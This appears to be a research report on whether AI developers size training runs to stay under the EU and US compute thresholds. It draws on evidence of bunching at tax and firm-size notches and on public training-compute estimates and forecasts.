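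Suppose AI developers can replace any amount of extra compute with a substitute that costs 50 percent more. A developer that wants a model as good as one from a $46 million run can train at the $40 million line and spend $9 million on the substitute. That costs $49 million, while the larger run would cost $51 million, including the cost of crossing the line. The substitute is the cheaper choice for matching runs of up to $50 million. In the equal race, 15 percent of runs would then be at the line, none would use between $40 million and $50 million of compute, and the gap below the line would close.

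This looks like the one-developer pattern, but it is weak evidence about safety. Most of the models at the threshold would be as capable as ones trained with more compute, and the developers would have spent just as much in total. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives some reason to expect such substitutes for training compute to keep improving. It estimated how many known algorithmic advances developers could have made under various limits on compute, and concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

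### What a large prize means for leaders and followers

The size of the prize is hard to observe, but spending gives a lower bound, since a company that pays $1 billion for a run must expect the prize to be worth at least that much. The table applies the equal-race solution to different prizes, with F set at $1 million.

| Line | Prize | Runs below the line | Runs at the line | Runs above the line |
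|---|---|---|---|---|
| European, K = $20 million | $30 million | 63% | 6.7% | 30% |
| | $100 million | 19% | 2% | 79% |
| | $1 billion | 1.9% | 0.2% | 97.9% |
| American, K = $200 million | $300 million | 66% | 0.7% | 33% |
| | $1 billion | 19.9% | 0.2% | 79.9% |
| | $10 billion | 2% | 0.02% | 98% |

For the leaders, neither line should make much difference. Even if F is $10 million, the high American estimate, only 0.2 percent of runs would stop at the line when the prize is $10 billion. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reached a similar conclusion about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but doesn't limit how fast companies develop their models. In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race because each company gains as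 much as before from going faster.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. In the model, when there are more than a certain number of competitors, companies race even though reaching the goal has negative expected value for them. They do so because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt a company whether or not it took part, according to UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three economists work. A charge of a few million dollars would hardly change that calculation.

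Followers have more reason to stop below the threshold. A company that trains a model for one language or industry has less to gain from winning, and it can often keep some customers without having the largest model. Its choice is closer to that of a developer without rivals. If models bunch below 10^25, they are more likely to come from companies like this than from those competing to build the most capable model.

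## How have firms and taxpayers responded to similar thresholds?

Economists have often looked for bunching at notches in tax and company law. They usually find it, though less than theory predicts. In several cases, much of the response was in the figures people reported, and their behavior changed less.

### How to measure a spike

A standard way of measuring bunching at a notch comes from Kleven and Waseem's study of income tax in Pakistan. They had every personal income tax return for 2006 to 2009, about 4 million in all, according to Waseem's *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, which contains a version of the study. Self-employed people faced 13 notches, which raised their tax rate from zero to 25 percent, and wage earners faced 20 smaller ones. At an income of 500,000 rupees, then worth roughly $6,000 to $8,000, one more rupee of income added 12,500 rupees to a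 self-employed person's tax bill and 5,000 to a wage earner's.

To work out how many people had moved, they needed the counterfactual distribution, which nobody can observe. They estimated it in four steps:

1. Sort taxpayers into bins 500 rupees wide and count the people in each bin.
2. Set aside the bins around the line and fit a smooth curve to the counts in the rest.
3. Extend the curve across the missing bins, to estimate how many people each would hold if there were no notch.
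4. Compare the estimates with the real counts to get the excess mass below the line and the missing mass above it.

The hard part is deciding how many bins to exclude when fitting the curve. The spike below each line was so sharp that the researchers could choose the lower edge of the excluded range by eye. For the upper edge, they assumed that everyone in the surplus had come from above the line. They started with the edge close to the line and moved it up in small steps, refitting the curve each time, until the number of people missing above the line equaled the surplus below it. Suppose the curve predicts 100 people per bin and the bin just below the line holds 400. The 300 extra people must be missing from higher bins. If those bins are five people short on average, it takes 60 of them to account for all 300. With bins 500 rupees wide, the excluded range ends 30,000 rupees above the line.

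About 60 percent of self-employed taxpayers reported an income in whole thousands, and the notches are also at round numbers, so there would be a small spike at 500,000 rupees even if the tax did not jump there. In one analysis, Kleven and Waseem left out everyone who reported in whole thousands. In another, they kept everyone, measured how strongly people favored equally round numbers where the tax did not jump, and subtracted that amount. They also allowed for people who round their monthly income, since 540,000 rupees a year is 45,000 a month. The two analyses gave similar results.

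Among self-employed people who did not round their reported incomes, the surplus of taxpayers at the four notches from 300,000 to 600,000 rupees was 1.7 to 5.5 times the number expected in a single income bin. The shortage of taxpayers above each notch faded out 35,000 to 40,000 rupees past it, so the most responsive people had cut their reported income by about 10 percent.

However, most people near a notch did not respond. Waseem reports that in the range just above each line, where everyone would be better off earning less, 51 to 86 percent of the self-employed and about 90 percent of wage earners had not responded. These shares come from comparing the number of people in the range with the number the curve predicts. They can also be used to estimate how large the spike would be if everyone could adjust. If 80 percent of people do not respond, the visible spike comes from the other 20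 percent, and the full spike would be five times as large.

Some of these people had misread the rules. Between 15 and 30 percent of the self-employed in the range had miscalculated the tax on the income they reported, compared with 5 to 10 percent of those just below the line. They seem to have learned, because almost nobody was still in the range after three years. Wage earners also had contracts that fixed their pay. Kleven and Waseem compared taxable income with the wages that employers had reported, and estimated that about two-thirds of the wage earners' response was a real change in earnings.

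Bunching was less precise at another threshold in the same tax system. Pakistan taxed people at the higher self-employed rates if at least half of their income came from self-employment, which raised the tax rate by an average of 6 percentage points for people with both wages and self-employment income. Many people got their self-employment share below half, but their shares were spread over a wide range instead of concentrated just under the threshold, probably because the mix of two incomes is harder to adjust precisely than a single total. There was also a cluster at exactly 50 percent, where the higher rates applied. These people may have been rounding, or they may not have known which rates applied at 50 percent.

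### French firms with 49 employees

Firms in France take on additional duties when they reach 50 employees. For example, they must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and send the Labor Ministry detailed information on all their staff. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2012, revised 2016) examined data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found a bulge in the number of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp fall at 50. American firms showed no such bulge.

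Garicano and colleagues used a power law for the counterfactual, in which the number of firms falls by the same proportion every time firm size doubles. French firms follow one power law up to the bulge and another, lower one well past 50 employees. A fixed charge would not explain the lower level among large firms, because it does not make an extra worker more expensive. They concluded that the duties act mainly like a 2.3 percent tax on each worker. They estimated the total loss at 3.4 percent of France's GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely.

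The size data came from tax forms, on which employers report their own number of employees. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees to get around the law?*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) recounted employees from payroll records, which are much harder to falsify because they list every worker for whom the firm pays social security contributions. Using the tax forms' definition of size, they found no spike at 49.

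They then compared the two figures for each firm. About half of firms with slightly fewer than 50 employees declared too few on the tax form, and the share jumped to about 70 percent at 50. Firms that actually had 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, so that they declared 49. This pattern continued among firms with more than 70 employees, and honest mistakes would not produce it.

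Askenazy and colleagues suggest that firms give false employee numbers on the form because the declared figure is usually the only public information on their size. It does not affect their tax. The legal count is complicated, and the authorities do not use payroll records to enforce the duties. A trade union looking for firms that ought to have a works council will look up the declared figure. The share of firms that had a works council, or were trying to elect one, jumped from about 25 to 60 percent when declared size passed 49.

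If firms at the threshold are mostly hiding workers, few of them have stayed small, and estimates of the economic damage that assume the declared figures are accurate are in doubt. Garicano and colleagues considered ways of evading the rules and report that their results hold up. The payroll data still seem to be better evidence of what causes the spike. They do not rule out that some firms really stay small, because they omit temporary agency workers, whom the legal count includes. A firm that kept its legal total at exactly 49 could therefore appear in the payroll data with 45 or 47 employees.

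### Research spending in China

China had a notch that rewarded firms for crossing it. A firm paid a lower corporate tax rate if it spent more than a certain share of its sales on research and development, and that share depended on the size of its sales. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) used tax records to study the effect in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, and found a large increase in the research spending that firms reported.

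In a 2019 version of their study, Chen and colleagues attributed 30 percent of the increase in reported research spending to firms relabelling other expenses. If a firm reported an extra 10 million yuan of research, about 3 million of it would on average have been other spending. In a summary for general readers, they mention administrative expenses as one source. The final article uses a different measure, in which relabelling accounts for 24.2 percent of reported research spending.

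The remaining 70 percent of the increase was real and seems to have been useful, since doubling research spending would raise a firm's productivity by an estimated 9 percent. French and Chinese firms may have responded differently because they differed in how much they could hide. A French employer could get down to 49 employees by leaving only a few people off a form. A Chinese firm well short of the research threshold might not have had enough other spending that it could plausibly relabel as research. By the same reasoning, an AI developer 3 percent over a compute threshold could probably get below it by reclassifying some of its compute, while one 30 percent over would have to train less.

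### When the duty is to disclose

The duties in the compute laws have more in common with the rules for publicly traded companies than with requirements for works councils and profit-sharing, which are expensive. Many American disclosure and governance rules apply once a company's public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold, exceeds a threshold. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2022) found significant bunching below these thresholds. According to Columbia Business School, the study compared the sizes of companies under each of three rules with those in the years before the rule existed. It therefore had an observed distribution for comparison, whereas Kleven and Waseem had to rely on a fitted curve.

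They also used the bunching to estimate what the rules cost. A company that keeps its float down gives up benefits such as cheaper access to capital, so the most it is willing to give up shows how expensive it thinks the rules would be. This reverses the earlier calculation of a developer's choice by inferring the crossing cost from how far a company cuts back. The estimated total for the median company was 4.1 percent of its market value, equivalent to $20.5 million for a company worth $500 million.

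That figure is less certain than the bunching. *The Costs of Firm Growth*, which uses a similar method, points out that more bunching indicates a heavier burden only if the cost of adjusting stays the same. A company can lower its float by borrowing more and relying less on shares. If this is cheaper than Ewens and colleagues assume, even a modest compliance cost could explain the spike. Ewens and colleagues also found that the rules had more effect on private companies deciding whether to go public than on public companies deciding whether to leave the market. An AI developer's equivalent decision would be whether to enter the European market.

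Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found that carmakers adjusted their fuel economy ratings precisely enough to just qualify for better treatment under two American policies. One is the Gas Guzzler Tax, which rises in steps as a car's fuel economy gets worse. The other is the label that shows buyers the car's rating. The label involves no tax, but it rounds to whole miles per gallon, so a car that gets 22.5 looks better than one that gets 22.4, even though they use almost the same amount of fuel.

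A disclosure rule can therefore cause bunching when customers care about what it discloses. It is less clear that AI customers care whether a model was trained with more or less than 10^25 FLOP.

Pakistan also had an income threshold that triggered a reporting duty. A wage earner with no other income did not have to file a tax return if wages were below 500,000 rupees and the employer had already reported them. Above that, the worker had to file. A tax notch applied at the same income, but a 2008 reform made it possible to separate the two effects. In a footnote, Waseem reports that the filing duty had a small and statistically insignificant effect.

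This evidence is limited, and it comes from a group that barely reacted to the tax either, but it matches what the theory predicts when F is very small. The filing duty resembles the light American duties on developers with less than $500 million in revenue, while the stock market rules are closer to the European duties.

### How much can a spike prove?

A spike at a threshold is good evidence that people respond to the threshold, provided nothing else would make them gather there, but it is harder to work out how strongly they respond. *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* (Blomquist, Newey and colleagues, 2021) proves that unless researchers assume something about how people's preferences are distributed, they can't learn anything about the size of the elasticity from the amount of bunching or the rest of the income distribution.

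Suppose 200 more people than expected earn exactly $100,000, where a notch begins. If there would otherwise have been 100 people in every $1,000 of income above the notch, the 200 came from the first $2,000, and nobody cut their income by more than about 2 percent. If there would have been only 20 people per $1,000, some came from as high as $110,000, and the response was about five times as strong. The spike is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart a researcher has to know how many people would have earned just over $100,000 without the notch. The researcher can't observe that number directly because those are the people who moved.

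The gap above a notch might show how far people moved to get below it, and Kleven and Waseem argue that this makes notches more informative than kinks. But there could also be few people in that range because few would have been there anyway. Kleven and Waseem rule this out by assuming that the distribution would be smooth without the notch. This assumption is plausible for the incomes of millions of taxpayers, but the estimated elasticity depends on it.

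Blomquist and colleagues also describe ways to solve the problem. Researchers can specify the shape of the distribution near the line, as Garicano and colleagues did with their power law, or accept weaker restrictions and report a range of possible elasticities. In an earlier version of the paper, Blomquist and colleagues show that researchers can also estimate the elasticity without restricting preferences if they observe people under different rules, as long as preferences stay the same.

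Some of the most convincing evidence comes from changes in the rules. Kleven and Waseem found that when Pakistan reformed its tax schedule for wage earners in 2008, both the spike and the gap disappeared wherever the reform removed a notch.

Waseem's essays include another example, based on about 24,000 corporate tax returns. Pakistani companies paid either 35 percent of their profits or 0.5 percent of their turnover, whichever was more. The two amounts are equal when profits are 1.43 percent of turnover, and companies bunched at that odd figure. The bunching vanished when the government removed the turnover tax in 2008. After bringing the tax back, the government doubled the rate in 2010, which moved the point where the two taxes are equal to 2.86 percent, and the bunching moved there too. This threshold is a kink rather than a notch, but the example shows that moving a threshold makes it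 much easier to tell whether the tax caused the bunching, even without a fitted curve.

Most of that bunching was probably evasion. Near the threshold, the tax rules gave companies little reason to change how much they produced but a strong reason to change the costs they reported. Small companies bunched more than large ones. Companies that sold to consumers also bunched more than those that sold only to other businesses, whose records the tax authority could check.

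Comparisons over time can also mislead, because other things may have changed as well. Ewens and colleagues have to assume that, without each rule, American companies' sizes would have stayed similar. A stock market boom between the two periods would move many companies past a fixed threshold. The problem is worse for quantities that grow as fast as training compute.

Another difficulty is that few people can choose exactly the quantity they want. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions*, by Anagol, Davids and colleagues, models each taxpayer as choosing from a few randomly drawn incomes. Someone with few options may end up near the threshold without reaching it, or stay just above a notch because nothing better was available. The spread of incomes around the threshold therefore indicates how limited people's options are. In simulations with such constraints, the usual methods could underestimate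 the elasticity and make the estimate look more certain than it was. The model is more realistic, but it does not resolve Blomquist and colleagues' objection, because it adds assumptions about behavior instead of removing them.

*Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* applies the model to South African tax records and finds that people and firms seemed to treat the income at which they first owed any tax as a notch, although the tax rises from zero without a jump. They may have misunderstood the schedule, or they may have disliked becoming taxpayers, apart from the money they would owe. If AI developers similarly dislike coming under a regulator's supervision, estimates of F based on staff time and fees are too low.

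A government can look for a spike just below its threshold to see whether developers are avoiding it, without estimating the elasticity. It needs the elasticity to predict how developers would respond if it doubled the cost of the duties or applied them at a different threshold.

### What AI developers have in common with these cases

A self-employed Pakistani who crossed one of the four main notches lost 2.5 percent of a year's income, and between half and six-sevenths of those who would have gained by moving below a notch stayed where they were. The charge at the European line is fairly large by comparison, since the middle estimate of F was about 5 percent of K there and half a percent in America. Developers should also be more attentive than the average taxpayer, because a company that spends $20 million on a training run can afford to ask a lawyer about the rules. The Pakistani figures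 therefore probably overstate how many developers would overlook the European line.

Developers also have good control over how much compute a training run uses. They can choose how many tokens to train on and can stop a run early, so they are more like self-employed people than employees on fixed contracts. They have less control over the total that the law counts, because it combines several activities, as income did at Pakistan's 50 percent line. Developers who want to stay below 10^25 operations may therefore end up scattered some way under it.

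The evidence on reporting is less encouraging for regulators. Relabelling made up about a third of the increase in China, and false figures seem to explain almost the whole spike in France. In both countries, firms supplied the figures themselves and the authorities had trouble checking them. Training compute is also self-reported and hard to check, although there are far fewer AI developers to watch than French employers.

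The main difference with AI training is that developers spend little time near the threshold. A French firm can stay at 49 employees for decades, and Pakistani taxpayers, who file a return every year, took up to three years to learn where the notches were. The size of a leading AI developer's preferred training run grows past the whole affected range within months, so the company may never plan a run within that range.

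There are also far fewer training runs than tax returns, which doesn't affect any one developer's decision but makes bunching below a threshold much harder to detect. In Pakistan, an income bin that held 400 people when the curve predicted 100 was clearly unusual, but three models just under 10^25 when one was expected could easily be chance.

A developer most resembles the French employers if its budget hardly grows and it trains a new model of around 10^25 FLOP each year. It faces the same threshold every time and calculates its own compute total.

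## How many models lie just below and above the two lines?

The best public record of training compute is Epoch AI's database. By its figures up to mid-2025, two models lie less than 20 percent below the European line of 10^25 FLOP, and five lie less than 20 percent above it. No model lies within a third of the American line of 10^26 FLOP. These numbers are small, and most depend on guesswork because developers rarely publish how much compute they used. For 2026, the most useful evidence is an Anthropic co-founder's statement on December 4 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

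### Where the figures come from

Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* describes five ways a compute figure can enter the database (its chart uses data retrieved on November 26, 2026). If the developer doesn't report the total, Epoch's researchers calculate it from the model's size and training data, from the chips and the length of the run, or from a reported cost. If they know none of these, they infer it from the model's scores on standard tests (benchmarks). Only a total reported by the developer counts as disclosed here.

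The database adds pre-training and fine-tuning together. A model's legal total in Europe can be higher, because it includes private synthetic data.

Epoch AI also publishes a list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. In November 2026 the list had 33 entries, the newest from around mid-2025. Twenty-five have a training compute figure. Epoch's researchers believe the eight without one, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, also reached 10^25 FLOP, based on their performance and the number of chips their developers own. Another 22 models are probably below the line, but the researchers could not rule out that they reached it.

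The models below 10^25 in the tables here come from the same database's *Compute-intensive models* table, whose newest entries date from February 2025.

The counts cover training runs, and a company can release several products from one run. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which count once because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. The European Commission counts the same way. The list of 33 is not limited to regulated models. It includes Chinese models that may never have been on sale in Europe, a Saudi model that its owner did not release, and Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training when the entry was written.

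The search was also more thorough above the line than below it. To find candidates, Epoch AI reviewed the companies known to have enough chips and looked for benchmark scores as good as those of the weakest models known to exceed 10^25. A model slightly below the line was less likely to turn up this way, so the counts there are more likely to be incomplete.

### The counts

The table divides the models by size and date. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act on December 9, 2023, and it came into force on August 1, 2024. A model on the boundary between two size bands is in the higher one.

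| Training compute (FLOP) | Before December 9, 2023 | December 9, 2023 to July 2024 | From August 2024 | All | Disclosed by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–8 × 10^24 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 8–10 × 10^24 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **European line** | | | | | |
| 10–12 × 10^24 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 12–20 × 10^24 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 20–30 × 10^24 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 3–5 × 10^25 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
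| 5–8 × 10^25 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 8–10 × 10^25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **American line** | | | | | |
| 10–12 × 10^25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12–20 × 10^25 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 20–30 × 10^25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3–5 × 10^26 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two rows below the European line stop in February 2025, and the rest run to mid-2025. They leave out three models that the original developer or another one made by further training a model already in the table. One of these, AI Singapore's SEA-LION V3, would otherwise be in the 8–10 band at 8.0 × 10^24. Almost all of that compute came from Meta's training of Llama 3.1 70B, and AI Singapore added about 1 percent.

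Developers disclosed two of the 35 figures in the table, about 10^25 for Inflection-2 and 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1 405B. All 35 models predate the European duties, which began in August 2025, so the table can only show how developers behaved while they knew the duties were coming.

### The models closest to the European line

| Model | Developer | Date | FLOP | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
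| Llama 3 70B | Meta | April 2024 | 7.9 × 10^24 | Average of two methods |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta | July 2024 | 7.9 × 10^24 | Average of two methods |
| Reka Core | Reka AI | April 2024 | 8.4 × 10^24 | Number of chips, assumed length of run |
| Grok-1.5 | xAI | March 2024 | 9.3 × 10^24 | Midpoint between Grok-1 and Grok-2 |
| Inflection-2 | Inflection AI | November 2023 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Disclosed as a round number |
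| Inflection-2.5 | Inflection AI | March 2024 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Company's comparison with GPT-4, then adjusted |
| Metabrain | Saudi Aramco | March 2024 | 1.05 × 10^25 | Size and training data |
| Pangu Ultra | Huawei | April 2025 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Size and training data |
| Mistral Large | Mistral AI | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Reported cost |
| GLM-4 | Zhipu AI | January 2024 | 1.2 × 10^25 | Training data, guessed size |

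Inflection AI announced the only disclosed training compute figure near the line about two weeks before negotiators agreed on the Act. It gave the total as roughly 10^25 FLOP, so the model could fall slightly above or below the line.

Some of the other models are close to the line only because of how someone estimated their training compute. For Grok-1.5, the closest model below the line, *Compute-intensive models* takes the geometric mean of the estimates for the previous Grok, at 2.9 × 10^24, and the next one, at 2.96 × 10^25. Those two estimates are about equally far from 10^25 on a log scale, so their midpoint falls near the line. The figure for Reka Core assumes that a start-up ran all 5,000 of its chips for two months at half their peak speed, and twelve more days at that rate would have put the model over the line.

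Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 used 40 percent as much compute as GPT-4. If GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25, Inflection-2.5 used 8.4 × 10^24, which is below the 10^25 line. Inflection-2.5 outperformed Inflection-2, so Epoch's researchers assumed it had used at least as much compute and raised the estimate to 10^25.

The compute estimate for Mistral Large is based on a newspaper report that Mistral spent less than €20 million. At €1.90 per chip-hour and 30 percent of peak speed, €20 million buys 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP, but €17 million buys about 9.6 × 10^24. If we accept Inflection AI's own claim and assume Mistral spent €17 million, the counts next to the line would change from two below and five above to four below and three above.

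The positions of the two Llama models could also shift depending on how their compute is estimated. An estimate from model size and training data puts each at 6.3 × 10^24. An estimate from chip-hours puts Llama 3 70B at 9.8 × 10^24 and Llama 3.1 70B at 9.98 × 10^24, 0.2 percent below the 10^25 line.

Two more models may belong just under the line. Epoch AI describes the compute Meta reported for its video generator, Movie Gen, as slightly under 10^25, and the compute for Yi Lightning, a Chinese language model, as just under 10^25. The list gives no exact figure for either model, so they are not in the tables.

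Of the models in the tables released after the Act came into force in August 2024, only Pangu Ultra is between 8 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25. Four are between 6 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^24: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, China Telecom's TeleChat2-115B, Meta's Llama 3.3 and one of Nvidia's Cosmos video models. Nine are above 2 × 10^25.

### The models closest to the American line

The nearest model below 10^26 is OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from February 2025. Epoch AI inferred a figure of 6.4 × 10^25 from the model's benchmark scores. Llama 4 Behemoth is next at 5.2 × 10^25, a preliminary figure based on its size and training data.

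The nearest model above the line is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Epoch's estimate of its training compute, 1.5 × 10^26, is speculative. Epoch's researchers started from the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they believe took 1 to 4 × 10^25, and reasoned that a larger and newer model would have taken more. They think the true figure is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so Opus 4 could be on either side of the line.

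Two models from xAI are further above it. Grok-3, released in February 2025, is estimated at 4.6 × 10^26, based on a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips and xAI's statement that the model used about 15 times as much compute as Grok-2. Grok 4 followed in July 2025 with about 5 × 10^26. In September 2026, Epoch AI still called it the largest known training run. The Grok 4 estimate relies on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as often vague.

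Even the number of models above 10^26 has changed in hindsight. Kumar and Manning reported two in April 2025, but the later list has only one from before that month, Grok-3. Presumably the researchers lowered their estimate for another model.

None of the models with a published estimate above 10^26 came out while President Biden's executive order was in force. Grok-3 came out four weeks after President Trump revoked it, so xAI probably did most of the training while the reporting duty still applied. Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4 all came out before California's SB 53.

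### Has a developer said that it sized a run to the law?

The developers' statements behind these figures are about costs, chips, or how a new model compares with an older one. None of them mentions limiting a run to stay below a legal threshold.

The nearest thing to an exception is a remark Anthropic made about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After the business professor Ethan Mollick wrote about the model in early 2025, Anthropic told him that it "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to a note by Mollick that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on a blog. Anthropic evidently knew the model was below 10^26, but it didn't explain the size of the run, and it said future models would be much bigger. The model's estimated training compute, 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, was also too far below the line for the line to be a likely explanation.

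A company that trimmed a training run to avoid regulation would have little reason to announce it, so the lack of such statements is weak evidence that no company has done it.

### What forecasters expected

Kumar and Manning published their forecast in April 2025. They started with all the computation that AI developers would have and then divided it among models:

1. The total grows by about 4.1 times a year. This is a weighted average of another researcher's projection of 3.4 and a historical rate of 6.3, with three times as much weight on the projection.
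2. Training models for release takes 40 percent of the total in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models and to experiments.
3. The largest model of the year takes somewhere between 5 and 50 percent of the training compute.
4. Models within a factor of ten of the largest one take about 90 percent of the training compute, models in the next tenfold band about 9 percent, and so on down.
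5. A computer draws random models from each band until it has used up that band's compute, then counts how many exceed each line. It repeats this 1,000 times.

The division in the fourth step comes from models released between 2017 and 2023. In 2023, for example, the models in the database used a total of 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP, and the largest was Google's Gemini Ultra at 5 × 10^25. Models between 5 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP used about 1.22 × 10^26 of that total. If those models had averaged 2 × 10^25, there would have been about six of them.

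The table gives their median forecasts for the number of models released by the end of each year, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

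The method gave 23 models above 10^25 by the end of 2024, and the database had 24. This was a fairly easy test, because Kumar and Manning had set the size of that year's largest model to match GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10^25. For 2023, the method's median and the real number were both four.

A month later, Epoch AI published its own forecast. Epoch first projected the compute of the largest training run from how much developers would spend on chips for it, how fast the chips would be and how long the run would last. It then assumed that other models would be distributed below that run as they had been in the past. It forecast about ten notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. The 2027 figure would be about ten if investment stalled and about 80 if it boomed.

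### How the forecasts compare with the counts

Kumar and Manning's forecast looks accurate up to mid-2025. The midpoint between their medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 is 34 models above 10^25, and the list has 33. At 10^26, the midpoint is between three and four, and three models had estimates above the line by July 2025: Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4.

For 2026 there is only indirect evidence. To match the median forecast, developers would have had to release 32 new models above 10^25 during the year and 17 above 10^26. Three facts suggest that the number above 10^26 may be lower than that:

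- Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, whereas Epoch's median forecast assumed growth of 18 percent a year.
- In September 2026, the largest known training run was still one from July 2025.
- Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP.

Secrecy could account for part of the shortfall. Stanford HAI also found that the most capable models are among the least transparent, with developers increasingly withholding parameter counts and training data sizes. The standard formula uses both numbers, so a large training run can go unrecognized even when the model is well known.

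### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, some with considerably less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. The models below 10^26 FLOP included some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude, attributed many recent gains to better algorithms, and acknowledged that disclosing this information hurt Anthropic competitively.

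McCandlish named no models and gave no totals. Some of the models presumably used more than 10^25 FLOP, because McCandlish expected a threshold at that level, which Anthropic now favors, to cover more of them.

It is also unclear which training the figure includes. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese report, describes it as the compute for a single training run. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, reports a later clarification that it includes post-training. The legal totals could still be higher, for example if Anthropic made a new model by further training an earlier one and left the original run's compute out of the figure.

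Vladimir Nesov, who regularly estimates the size of AI models, tried to work out which models McCandlish meant in a reply to backslashN. Nesov thinks the statement is consistent with Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26, and probably Opus 5.5 too. The models below the line would then include some versions of Opus, probably 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly 5.0.

Nesov previously guessed that pre-training the Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10^26 operations, but now suspects that Anthropic used about half as many chips as that guess implied. Nesov also now thinks the company trained the models with 16-bit numbers instead of the faster 8-bit ones. An outsider who wrongly assumes 8-bit training will double the estimate.

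The statement also casts doubt on the figure of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4. If several later versions of Opus took less than 10^26, Opus 4 may have as well. Without Opus 4, the table would have no models between GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 and Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26.

McCandlish was speaking only of released models. On the same day, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) charted how well Anthropic's models predict text after pre-training. 机器之心 points out that the chart includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November one is markedly more capable than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. California's law also counts unreleased models, so a complete count for the American line would have to include any of these three that are above it.

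### Do the leading models use 10^27?

Based on past growth, about 10^27 FLOP is a reasonable guess for today's leading models. That is ten times the level that most of the 2026 Claude models stayed below. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on November 5, finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, that trend would pass 10^27 in December 2025 and reach about 5 × 10^27 in December 2026.

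But no model in the tables is that large, and Grok 4 is only half that size. Anthropic has delayed pre-training one model until January 2027. Nesov expects it to be the company's first model of that size and guesses that it will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations.

Both claims could still be true if most of Anthropic's releases are below 10^26 while a few of the largest models, from Anthropic or its rivals, are many times bigger. McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than other developers but cannot see their figures, so its totals may be a poor guide to the size of OpenAI's or Google's runs.

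## Could the data reveal bunching if it were there?

Public estimates of training compute probably could not reveal bunching. Under the middle estimate of F in Europe, developers would shrink about four of every 30 runs between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP to the threshold. A researcher with exact compute figures would have roughly an even chance of noticing this, but it would be almost undetectable in the estimates available to outsiders.

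### How many models would have to move

A power calculation estimates how likely a study is to detect an effect of a given size. Suppose that, without any law, each order of magnitude would contain 30 models, evenly spread on a log scale. That is slightly more than the 23 models with published figures between 10^25 and 10^26.

A spike would appear as extra models just below the line, for example between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25. Without a law, that band would contain 2.9 models on average, but the number would vary by chance. If the models are independent, the count follows a Poisson distribution and would be six or more about 7 percent of the time and seven or more about 3 percent. By the usual 5 percent standard, a researcher would need to find at least seven models there before calling it a spike.

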